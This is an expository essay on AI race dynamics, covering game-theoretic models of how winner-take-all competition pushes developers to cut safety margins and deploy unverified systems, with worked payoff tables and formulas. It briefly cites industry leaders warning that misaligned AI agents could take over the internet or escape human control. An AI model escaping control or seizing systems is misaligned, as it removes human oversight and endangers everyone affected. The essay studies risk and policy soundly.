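# Racing and winner-take-all expectations as pressure to deploy unverified AI

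## The argument and its terms

An AI race is a contest in which several developers or states pursue the same AI capability and each expects to gain from reaching it first. Many AI researchers, and a fair number of AI company leaders, think such a race pushes its participants to deploy *unverified AI*, meaning systems put to use before their developer has adequate evidence that they are safe. The underlying idea predates modern AI, and economists were modelling patent races by 1979. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) builds on that work and on a 2016 model. Stuart Armstrong and colleagues used that model to show how the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be careful.

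The race argument is meant to explain why people who say their product could cause a catastrophe keep building it. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, worried in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet. Sam Altman, who runs its rival OpenAI, acknowledged in the same month that AI could escape human control (Umoh, 2026, *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*). By then, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, according to Fortune (2026). Both companies kept building, and OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a November 2026 statement in favour of limits on superintelligence, also calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

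AI companies may keep developing powerful AI for reasons other than racing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives three reasons for not stopping: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes safe AI is possible. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Only the first is a reason to race, since the other two would hold even for a company with no rivals. The fact that these companies keep going therefore proves little about competition. The race argument adds a mechanism by which a developer that would rather go slowly ends up going fast.

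### The steps

1. **Being first is worth much more than being second.** The difference is the *first-mover advantage*: what a developer gains from arriving first that it would not gain from arriving second with an equal product. At the extreme the contest is *winner-take-all*, and the first to finish gets nearly the whole prize. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that extreme for artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most intellectual work. The assumption matters because standard investment theory gives a firm with a risky, irreversible project a good reason to wait, and the reason gets stronger as mistakes get more expensive. Waiting is worth much less if a rival may take everything in the meantime. The sections on decisive power and on the commercial value of being first test this premise.

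2. **Safety work costs time.** What a hurried developer can cut is its *safety margin*: the time, money and testing it spends on lowering the chance of harm, beyond what the system needs in order to work at all. (Even a reckless company fixes the bugs that lose it customers.) Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, rests the case for slowing down on this premise in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. Some researchers call the delay an "alignment tax". The records of AI companies and of other industries show something of how heavy the tax is.

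3. **Each developer bears only part of the harm it risks.** A disaster would fall mostly on people who have no say in the decision. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, describe the other side of the same coin: a developer that slows down for safety pays a direct competitive cost, while the benefit goes to society at large. The section on the number of rivals and the sharing of harm takes up how much this matters, and whether it gets worse as the field gets more crowded.

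4. **So each developer cuts its safety margin.** This follows only if the gain from speed outweighs the developer's own share of the added danger. The race-to-the-precipice model works out when it does. Experiments with people and language models, and the conduct of real companies, are evidence on whether anyone behaves that way.

5. **Each cut gives the others a reason to cut.** A rival that tests less arrives sooner, and the careful developer must then test less too or risk losing the prize. *Restraint*, choosing to develop or deploy more slowly than one could for the sake of safety, becomes expensive for whoever tries it alone. The sections on games of mutual restraint, on hidden progress and on beliefs about falling behind examine this step, and the 2026 attempts at a joint slowdown put it to a practical test.

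The chain can break at several points. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states the argument in much this form, then warns against reading it as a law, because liability, coordination and the commercial benefits of reliable systems can all change the outcome. Amodei goes further and thinks step 5 can run in reverse. When new recruits have chosen Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he tells them to say so to the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few such conversations, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". He also grants that the commercial race to the bottom is "very real", and that a safety-minded company at the front speeds up the whole field.

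### A small example

Two food vans, Ana's and Ben's, sell breakfast side by side at a market every morning. Both cook on bottled gas, and checking the hoses takes half an hour. Together the vans make $200 a morning. If they open at the same time, they split it evenly. If one opens while the other is still checking its hoses, the first makes $160 and the other makes $40.

An unchecked van has a one in a thousand chance of starting a fire each morning. A fire would cost Ana $20,000, Ben $20,000 and the other stallholders $60,000 between them. On average, each morning an unchecked van therefore costs Ana $20, Ben $20 and the other stallholders $60 between them.

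A *payoff table* lists what each party gets from every combination of choices. Here it shows average dollars per morning, after the cost of fires:

| | Ben checks | Ben skips the check |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana checks** | Ana 100, Ben 100 | Ana 20, Ben 140 |
| **Ana skips the check** | Ana 140, Ben 20 | Ana 60, Ben 60 |

If Ben checks, Ana gets $100 by checking and $140 by skipping. If Ben skips, she gets $20 by checking and $60 by skipping. Skipping is better for her whatever Ben does, which makes it her *dominant choice*, and because the table is symmetrical, it is Ben's too. Both therefore skip and get $60, though each would have gotten $40 more if both had checked. This outcome is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no party can gain by changing only its own choice. Game theorists call this pattern the prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum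 grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the name to AI companies. The name may not fit them, since a modest change to the numbers produces a different game.

Ana's decision to skip the hose check does $100 of damage on an average morning, and she bears $20 of it. The other $80 is an *externality*, meaning harm that falls on others and that the decider therefore ignores. If she had to pay for all the damage her van caused, she would check her hoses, because skipping the check earns her only $60 in trade.

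The $60 Ana gains by starting early all comes from Ben's sales, because her early start creates no new customers. If the market banned sales before eight, skipping the check would gain her nothing and still cost her $20, so she would check even if no one made her liable for fires. Her incentive to skip therefore depends on both a prize that moves between rivals and a harm that falls on other people, and removing either one is enough here to make her check. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* similarly splits AI developers' incentive to race into a contest part, an externality part and a part that comes from discounting (giving less weight to gains and losses the later they arrive), and works out the size of each.

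A *hazard* is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Here it is the chance of a fire on any one morning, which is about two in a thousand when both vans are unchecked. Over a hundred mornings, the chance of a fire rises to about 18%. The hazard is shared, because Ben's careful check of his own hoses does not protect him from Ana's.

The result depends on the figures. If a fire would cost Ana $80,000 instead of $20,000, skipping the check would lose her $80 a morning on average to gain $60, so she would check no matter what Ben did. A large enough private loss makes even a selfish competitor careful. AI developers have a much harder time knowing the figures than Ana does, because nobody can look up the chance that a new model will cause a disaster. They also can't easily see what a rival is doing. Finding that out is called *monitoring*,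 which is different from verifying that an AI system is safe. For example, Ben can watch Ana check her hoses every morning without learning whether the hoses are sound.

### Two races and two kinds of deployment

In the commercial race, companies compete for customers, revenue, staff and investment. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) warns that this competition may distort how they weigh the costs and benefits of developing AI responsibly. It quotes OpenAI's Charter, in which the company expresses concern about late-stage development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". But a government has authority over these companies, and can require safety tests of all of them at once or make them pay for the damage they do.

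The strategic race is between states, chiefly the United States and China, and no comparable authority stands above them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes this point and adds that officials might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI if lagging behind a rival seemed unacceptable. They also see more at stake than market share, including a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to let its holder impose its will on all rivals.

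Results about one race do not necessarily apply to the other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh model two profit-maximising firms and say only that their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. One expert consulted by Saeri and colleagues thought that AI companies could slow their race fairly easily, for example by forming a jointly owned insurer through which they policed one another, but was less certain about states. In practice the two races overlap. When the head of an American company argues that authoritarian states must not develop the technology first, he is giving a strategic reason for a commercial firm to keep building, and an outsider will struggle to tell which race drove a particular decision.

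"Deployment" also covers both external deployment, which puts a system into products for customers or the public, and internal deployment, which puts it to work inside an organisation. An AI developer can use its newest model to help build the next one, so the pressure to start internal use early comes more from the pace of research than from sales. Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Because this kind of use has no customers, lost sales and complaints do little to restrain it. A company can also delay a public release for safety reasons while racing ahead with the same model internally.

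### How seriously specialists take the argument

Between September and November 2025, Saeri and colleagues ran a three-round Delphi study that drew on 272 experts in 37 countries. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The experts considered 24 risks, including "competitive dynamics", which the study defines as developers or "state-like actors" rapidly developing and deploying AI for strategic or economic advantage, increasing the risk that they release unsafe and error-prone systems.

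For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), for the period to 2030. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. If organisations and governments carried on as they were, competitive dynamics had a mean severity of 3.49, which put it level at the top of the list with dangerous AI capabilities and AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks. The experts gave it a 16.6% chance of catastrophic harm (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%). If they instead made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the danger, that chance fell to about 7%, one of the largest falls for any risk. The study does not show whether the experts thought racing was unusually easy to fix or whether the fall was large only because the starting figure was high.

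These numbers come from a small group, because experts rated only the risks on which they claimed expertise and just 68 of the 272 claimed it for competitive dynamics. The group was probably also a worried one, since Saeri and colleagues concede that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more concerned than their peers. They also concede that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher odds than forecasters with a good track record do.

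It is also hard to say exactly what the 68 were rating. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classes race dynamics as a "risk amplifier", something that makes other harms more likely. The Delphi study lists them alongside the harms they would amplify, so the same imagined disaster could count under two or three headings. The experts' written comments also describe different problems. One expected firms to release models even when they knew internally that outsized harm was probable, and thought the pressure would be stronger than in the car or chemical industries because the winner takes all. Another described chatbots that tell vulnerable users whatever keeps them talking, which is a harm of competition but hardly of a race to be first. When all 272 experts, not only the self-declared specialists, picked up to three risks that worried them most, competitive dynamics was not among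 the five most common choices.

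## The race-to-the-precipice model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team faces much the same choice that Ana faces over her hose check, and the model calculates how much safety each would give up. It is simple enough to solve on paper, and much of the later formal work on AI races extends or challenges it.

### The set-up

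In the model, *n* teams compete to build an AI first. Each team has a capability *c*, which represents its talent, money and other resources and is drawn at random from 0 to μ, with every value equally likely. Each team also picks a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability equal to its *s*. Otherwise, it causes a disaster that ruins everyone, including the losing teams.

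A team gets 1 if it builds a successful AI and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival builds a successful AI, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is *enmity*. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The term "enmity" is slightly misleading, because two firms with no ill will toward each other can still have a high *e* if the loser goes bankrupt.

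Complete safety always lowers a team's score by one point, so μ measures how widely capability varies relative to that penalty. If μ is 3, the best possible team is ahead of the worst by three times the penalty, and cutting corners often makes no difference to who wins. If μ is 0.5, a less capable team can beat a much more capable one by neglecting safety.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, which they suggest real teams might reach by reducing their safety in small steps as they respond to one another.

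### When no team knows where it stands

In the first case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was or which approach would work. Since all the teams are in the same position, they all choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*.

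Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning gives it *s* on average, while losing to an equally careful rival gives it *s*(1 − *e*), so winning is worth *se* more than losing. The gain from trimming is therefore ε*se*/μ. The cost is that the team's AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, but this matters only if the team wins, which it would have done anyway with probability 1/*n*. The cost is ε/*n*. In equilibrium the two are equal:

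*se*/μ = 1/*n*, and so *s* = μ/(*en*).

If μ/(*en*) is more than 1, teams choose complete safety and there is no risk. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*).

Extra rivals lower safety here because they make each team less likely to win, and a team's own risk-taking harms it only if it wins. Higher enmity lowers safety because it makes losing worse. A larger μ raises safety because a small cut in safety is less likely to change which team finishes first.

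### When teams know more

In the private-information case, each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. A team with capability *x* beats all the others with probability (*x*/μ)ⁿ⁻¹. Balancing gain against loss as before gives *s* = *x*/*k*, capped at 1, where *k* = *en* − *e* + 1. Weak teams therefore take the most risk. They seldom win, so lowering their safety seldom hurts them, and it raises their small chance of winning by a large proportion.

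With public information, every team knows every other team's capability, and only the gap Δ between the top two matters. Suppose Δ is 0.4 and *e* is 1, which means the second team regards defeat as no better than disaster. If the leader chose complete safety, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.6, and it would prefer a 60% chance of success to certain defeat. The leader has to lower its own safety until overtaking is not worthwhile. To draw level with a leader whose safety is *s*, the second team must drop to *s* − Δ, which is also the most it can expect to get by winning. If it stays behind, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. It therefore stays behind as long as *s* is no more than Δ/*e*, and the leader chooses exactly that level, or 1 if Δ is larger than *e*. In this example, the more capable team wins with a safety of 0.4 and runs a 60% risk of disaster.

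Averaging over all the capabilities that the teams might have gives the overall chance of disaster:

| What teams know | Condition | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | μ < *en* | 1 − μ/(*en*) |
| Nothing | μ ≥ *en* | 0 |
| Own capability | μ < *k* | 1 − *n*μ/((*n* + 1)*k*) |
| Own capability | μ ≥ *k* | *k*ⁿ/((*n* + 1)μⁿ) |
| Everyone's capability | μ < *e* | 1 − μ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) |
| Everyone's capability | μ ≥ *e* | 1 − μ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) + (μ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)μⁿ) |

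Take two teams with μ = 3 and *e* = 1. With no information, *en* is 2, which is less than 3, so both teams are completely safe. With private information *k* is also 2, and the risk is 2²/(3 × 3²) = 4/27, or about 0.15. With public information it is 1 − 3/3 + 2³/(3 × 3²) = 8/27, or about 0.30. The same formulas give the other rows here:

| μ = 3 | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
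| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.33 |

Going from two teams to five raises the risk more than any amount of information does, and halving enmity reverses nearly all of that increase. These figures are not forecasts, because nobody has measured μ or *e* for real AI developers and the results are sensitive to both. If μ is 1 instead of 3, for example, the two-team risks rise from 0, 0.15 and 0.30 to 0.50, 0.67 and 0.67.

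### Why knowing more makes things worse

Armstrong and colleagues were most surprised to find that information raises risk. This happens partly because safety can't exceed 1, which represents complete safety. Two uninformed teams with μ = 3 and *e* = 1 have so little incentive to cut corners that the formula gives them a safety of 1.5, which the cap reduces to 1. When such teams learn their positions, good news can't make them any safer, but bad news can make them much more reckless.

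Public information is more dangerous than private information when capability varies widely. With private information, only weak teams take risks, so the winner is dangerous only if *every* team is weak, and the chance of that shrinks like 1/μⁿ as μ grows. With public information, a close second team is enough to make the winner dangerous, and the chance of that shrinks only in proportion to 1/μ. Private information can be more dangerous when μ and *e* are both low. With two teams, μ = 0.4 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 0.82 with private information and 0.73 with public information.

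Private information also produces the one case in which extra teams help. With *e* = 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 0.030 to 0.013, because a larger field is less likely to have a weak winner. The benefit runs out quickly. The formula gives its lowest risk at four teams, and by ten the risk is up to 0.17, since each team cuts more deeply as the field grows. Under public information the move from two teams to five more than doubles the risk, from 0.10 to 0.22. Armstrong and colleagues don't recommend splitting teams up on the strength of this, and point out that someone would have to make the divided teams forget each other's capabilities. (Models of market structure, which the next section covers, treat the number of rivals more realistically.)

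### Wide gaps and narrow gaps

In the abstract of the journal version, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) added that their results point toward safer AI only if those results hold in more realistic models. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) built a more realistic model, in which two states race to develop a dangerous military technology, and the finding about information held only in part.

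They argue that learning about a rival can either lower or raise the risk. If a state discovers a wide gap, the laggard sees that cutting corners won't help and the leader has room to be careful. If it discovers a narrow gap, both cut safety heavily. The 2013 model already contains both effects. In the two-team example above, with public information, the gap is wide enough for complete safety in four cases out of nine. In the other five, the average risk is 0.53. The overall risk of 0.30 is the average across all nine.

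What Emery-Xu and colleagues change is the rule for winning. In the 2013 model the team with the higher score always wins, even if its lead is microscopic, so evenly matched teams have an enormous incentive to shave off a little more safety. Real research involves luck. In the newer model a state with a given lead in score wins with probability

1/(1 + exp(−*m* × lead)),

where *m* is the *decisiveness* of the race. At *m* = 0 the winner is a coin toss. With a lead of 0.1, a tenth of the price of complete safety, the leader wins 52% of the time at *m* = 1, 65% at *m* = 6 and 88% at *m* = 20. As *m* grows without limit, the model turns back into that of Armstrong and colleagues.

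Races are more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning *m* is higher. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that when states have no information or only private information, risk rises with *m* wherever it isn't zero. For public information, they prove only that risk is higher at very large *m* than at very small *m*, though in their simulations it rises steeply over most of the range. At very low *m*, nobody cuts corners because doing so barely improves the odds of winning.

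Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that public information is safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive. For two evenly matched states, a small cut in safety raises the chance of winning by roughly *m*/4 times the size of the cut, where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. As *m* falls, the incentive to cut safety weakens, and states that know they are evenly matched quickly become more careful. States that know only their own strength can't tell when they are too far behind to win or comfortably ahead, and they are slower to become careful. In the paper's plotted example, with μ = 1.44 and *e* = 0.9, public information is safer until *m* reaches about 6.

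I would not lean on that 6.

It comes from a single pair of values. At that pair, the 2013 formulas, which describe the limit of a perfectly decisive race, give a risk of 0.49 under both private and public information. Other values would put the crossing elsewhere. Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that *m* is hard to quantify in any real race, so the useful result is the direction of the effect.

They illustrate the theory with four historical races:

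| | Narrow gap | Wide gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Private information** | South Africa's nuclear programme: low risk | US–Soviet missile race: high risk |
| **Public information** | Space race: high risk | Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

The space race fits best. The Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in October 1957, and the United States, which had let its own satellite programme drift, had a satellite in orbit four months later. The missile race fits less well because American planners rushed in the false belief that they were behind, and the model doesn't allow for false beliefs of that kind. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. South Africa is a strange example of a narrow gap, since it was never close to matching either superpower. The table has one case chosen for each cell, so it shows that the theory can describe history but doesn't test the theory.

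The atomic bomb is their example of decisiveness rising during a race. In 1939–40, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the uncertainty had shrunk enough for the United States to forecast how long a bomb would take. Spending rose sharply, and the Trinity test later went ahead although the physicist Edward Teller had worried that a fusion reaction might ignite the atmosphere. But by 1942 the United States was also at war with Germany, so enmity had risen along with decisiveness, and their effects can't be separated in this case.

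For AI, this suggests that openness about capabilities helps early on, while it is unclear what to build, and becomes dangerous near the end, when everyone knows. Emery-Xu and colleagues warned in 2023 that hype about language models might make the race look more decisive than it was, and cited experts who thought human-level AI was decades away. That reassurance has held up poorly, as Amodei's 2026 warning shows. Emery-Xu and colleagues also expect states that foresee rapid progress to believe *m* is high.

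In these models, teams choose once and can't make their restraint depend on what a rival does, so they can use information only to decide how hard to race. The results are therefore not an argument against monitoring an agreement. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that information plays a different role where agreements are possible, and can leave everyone better off.

Sharing the technology is different from sharing news about it. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), argues that giving everyone the same algorithms or source code brings developers closer together, much as a lower μ would. He imagines a safety method that takes six months to install once the rest of the system is finished. A developer with a long lead can take those months, but one in a tight race would lose its lead to someone less careful. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier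 AI* reaches the opposite result for an ideal case in which every lab publishes its findings at once, because then no lab can get ahead. In practice, labs delay publication and keep some secrets, so one could still gain a small lead and Bostrom's concern could still apply.

### How much rests on the assumptions

The most important assumption is how bad a disaster is compared with losing. At *e* = 1, a team considers losing to a rival that builds safe AI as bad as a disaster. If "disaster" means human extinction, this is a strange view for a company to hold, since its staff and owners would survive a competitor's success. If losing is instead a hundredth as bad as a disaster (*e* = 0.01), the risk with five teams, μ = 3 and public information falls from 0.54 to less than 0.01. The model produces very dangerous races only when teams consider losing comparably bad to a disaster. This might be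 true of states that expect a victorious rival to subjugate them, or of developers that expect a disaster to be recoverable or count only their own losses.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* concludes instead that players race no matter how large the catastrophe is. In that model the harm falls on everyone equally, so it cancels out of the comparison that determines when each player moves. The models seem to disagree because they differ on whether a developer's own caution affects the odds of disaster. A team in the 2013 model makes disaster less likely by winning with a higher *s*, so it has a reason to care how bad the disaster would be, but a developer has no such reason if it thinks the danger will be the same whoever wins.

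Emery-Xu and colleagues also let states differ in how much they mind a disaster. If autocracies mind less, they cut safety more, and a democracy cuts it more when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that autocracies mind less, and support this with evidence that democracies take more care to limit casualties in war.

Armstrong and colleagues also assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. But a losing developer may also have a dangerous system, and may have tested it less. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore model overall safety as a weighted average of the winner's and the loser's safety, and find that risk rises as the loser's weight grows. This is because the loser tends to be weaker and more reckless, and because each state has less reason to be careful when its rival gets part of the benefit. In the two-team example with no information,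 giving winner and loser equal weight raises the risk from 0 to 0.25.

The model also has only one prize and one choice of safety level. Real companies sell a succession of AI models, so losing one round needn't be final, and a company whose leaders become alarmed can add precautions later. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* lets firms adjust their speed continually instead of choosing once, which allows forms of restraint that are impossible in a one-shot game.

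The 2013 model also doesn't let anyone learn to achieve safety with less effort. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, examines when states deploy a technology before learning how to minimise its risks. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is weak, the laggard doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues also report this work's finding that a wider gap between leader and laggard lowers risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. A wide gap may therefore reduce the risk in a race between companies but not in one between bitter enemies.

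### Sharing the winnings

Enmity, *e*, looks like the easiest quantity in the model to change. The technology largely determines μ, although Armstrong and colleagues suggest steering research toward approaches in which teams gain little from recklessness. They suggest lowering *e* by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims.

Developers could also agree in advance to share the prize through a *windfall clause*, a promise to give away a large part of any enormous profits they make from AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds this promise to the 2013 model by having the winner donate a share τ of the prize. Firms may value donations less than their own profits, so the model also includes the donation enmity *d*, which measures how bad a firm considers the donations, from 0 (as good as keeping the money)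 to 1 (as bad as a disaster).

The winner of a safe race now gets 1 − τ*d*. A loser gets τ*e* back, so to speak, because it no longer minds who earned the donated part, and the difference between winning and losing shrinks from *e* to (1 − τ)*e*. Dividing this difference by the winner's new payoff gives the effective enmity:

*e* × (1 − τ)/(1 − τ*d*).

If firms pledge half the prize (τ = 0.5) to causes they value fully (*d* = 0), enmity halves. For five teams with μ = 3 and *e* = 1, this lowers the risk under public information from 0.54 to 0.33. If *d* is 0.4, enmity falls only to 0.625 and the risk to 0.40, and if *d* is 1, the pledge has no effect.

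Firms can benefit from signing because the lower chance of disaster can outweigh the profit each gives up. With two firms, μ = 2 and *e* = 0.5, Bova and colleagues find that both gain from pledging the entire prize as long as *d* is no more than about 0.4. Signing is more attractive in more dangerous races. In the five-team race with *e* = 1, the same calculation gives a limit of about 0.91, so firms would pledge the entire prize even to causes they considered only slightly better than a catastrophe.

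Getting firms to sign, and to pay, is harder. A firm that stays out would get the extra safety for free, so Bova and colleagues propose a clause that takes effect only once every competitor has joined. That gives each competitor a veto, and a firm that already knows it is far enough ahead to be completely safe may well use it, because it has nothing to gain by signing. Bova and colleagues argue that most firms would still prefer a clause to none after learning their positions, although the leader would want to weaken a strict one. They also acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. The clause would then fail to bind the firm it was meant for. The scheme also needs a prize that the winner can share, which is much easier with profits than with a state's military advantage over its rivals.

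## The number of rivals and the sharing of harm

A windfall clause weakens the contest for the prize but does not reduce the externality. Both pressures led Ana to skip her hose check when she had only one rival. If five vans shared the square, each would have more trade to win from rivals and would bear a smaller share of the damage from any fire, so a crowded race ought to be more dangerous. Economists who have modelled this since 2025 disagree about whether it is, mostly because they make different assumptions about whose carelessness causes the disaster.

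### One budget for speed and safety

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Safety lowers the chance that AGI, once built, causes a catastrophe, but it slows the firm down. If the same total resources are spread across more firms, the industry puts more of that total into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

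A simple contest shows how adding rivals can strengthen the incentive to cut safety. Suppose each firm's chance of winning equals its share of the industry's total speed. If one of two equal firms goes 1% faster, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 50.25%. If one of ten equal firms does the same, its chance rises from 10% to about 10.09%. The gain is smaller in the larger field, but the expected harm to the firm from cutting safety shrinks even more if its carelessness can hurt it only when it wins, as in the race-to-the-precipice model. A firm in a field of ten wins a fifth as often as one in a field of two, while its gain from going faster is still more than a third as large.

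### Racing for a prize that isn't worth winning

As the number of rivals grows, AGI can become so dangerous that even the winner should expect a net loss from it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a critical market size at which this happens, and show that firms still race in markets larger than that.

Suppose four equal firms compete for a prize of 100, which the winner collects if its AGI is safe. A disaster costs every firm 300, and its probability is 40% whoever enters. Even a firm that was certain to win would expect 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 300 = −60. A firm with a one-in-four chance of winning expects

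0.6 × 100/4 − 0.4 × 300 = 15 − 120 = −105.

A firm that stays out still suffers any disaster but has no chance of the prize, so its expected payoff is −120, which is 15 worse than if it raced. As Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

The result depends on the assumption that the probability of disaster is 40% with or without this firm. If the firm's absence lowered the probability to 35%, its average loss from staying out would also be 105, and any larger reduction would make staying out the better choice. A reduction of five percentage points isn't obviously implausible, since a smaller field is safer in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues.

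The firm also assumes that the others are racing. If none of them were, entering alone would give it −60 and staying out would give it 0, so it would stay out. The same figures can therefore lead to all four firms racing or to none racing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that developers are mistaken to treat the race as given, because racing raises the risk and makes opponents more likely to race.

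Firms in this position have a selfish reason to ask for regulation. A rule that stopped all four would be worth 105 to each, and Bueno de Mesquita suggests this may be why some AI companies call for industry-wide rules while investing billions in development.

The critical market size also matters for policies that restrict computing power. Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on how dangerous AGI is when it arrives reverses at the critical size. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, extra resources can make AGI safer when there are few firms, because the firms can then increase both speed and safety. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. The model also provides a reason for a cautious government project, which could encourage private firms to be more careful.

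### When two rivals are the worst case

A year earlier, one of the same economists had reached nearly the opposite result. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) finds that a single developer is safest, two are the most dangerous, and adding more makes all of them more careful.

In this model, every player finishes with a product, and looser restrictions make the product stronger. But if any player loosens its restrictions past some unknown critical level, the disaster hits all of them. The risk to everyone therefore depends on the player with the loosest restrictions. A stricter player weakens its own product without making anyone safer, so all the players end up equally reckless.

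Players may run a large risk of disaster even if each would lose ten times as much in a disaster as it would gain by winning. Under that assumption, if a product twice as strong as its only rival wins eight times out of nine, the risk is 6.7% with two players and 6.1% with three. If even a slightly stronger product nearly always wins, the risk is about 42% with two players and 40% with three.

An extra rival helps here because it makes a small increase in recklessness less likely to change who wins, while a disaster still harms each player almost as much as before. Polborn writes, "dead is dead, no matter how many other players die". In the simple contest above, by contrast, a firm that is unlikely to win can give less weight to the risk from its own carelessness.

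Polborn's formula probably overstates how safe a race with many players is. With ten players and the weaker advantage for strength, it gives a risk of 2.6%. But the formula ensures only that no player would gain from a small change in recklessness. At the 2.6% risk, a player would gain by doubling its recklessness, which would raise its chance of winning from 10% to 47% and add only 2.6 percentage points of risk. If players must not gain from larger changes either, the risk with ten players is still lower than with two, but by less than the formula implies. Complete recklessness by everyone is also an equilibrium in this model for any number of players.

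Which result applies to AI depends on who can cause the disaster. A firm that expects to lose the race can use that to excuse its carelessness if only the first AGI is dangerous, but not if a badly tested system from any developer could cause the disaster.

### How much of the hurry comes from the contest

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan quantifies the two forces. In the model, three labs go through a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. Going slower gives safety research more time to reduce the danger at each stage. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three, so a lab that speeds up counts only a third of the damage it risks. Arriving early also improves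 its odds of winning a commercial prize.

Gan compares the race with a common rule that sets the same research share for every lab, at whatever level gives the labs the highest combined payoff. (This leaves out what a catastrophe or a delay would cost everyone else.) The two middle rows each remove one force:

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
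|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest, but no externality | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Externality, but no contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest alone lowers it by 63 points, or 91% of the total reduction. If the externality is removed first, the chance of catastrophe falls to 33%, and removing the contest then accounts for only the remaining 39% of the reduction. Averaged over the two orders, the contest's share is 65%.

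The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the harm gives every private reason for speed three times as much weight, and the prize is one of those reasons. Gan expresses this as a threshold, the reduction in hazard that would persuade a lab to accept one more month of delay:

*nr* + κ(*n* − 1)π.

Here *n* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. With three labs, the threshold is about 8.3% a month. Ordinary impatience accounts for 0.25 percentage points of this, the externality for 0.5 and the contest for 7.5. Under the common rule the threshold is 0.25%, so a racing lab requires 33 times as much added safety to accept a month's delay.

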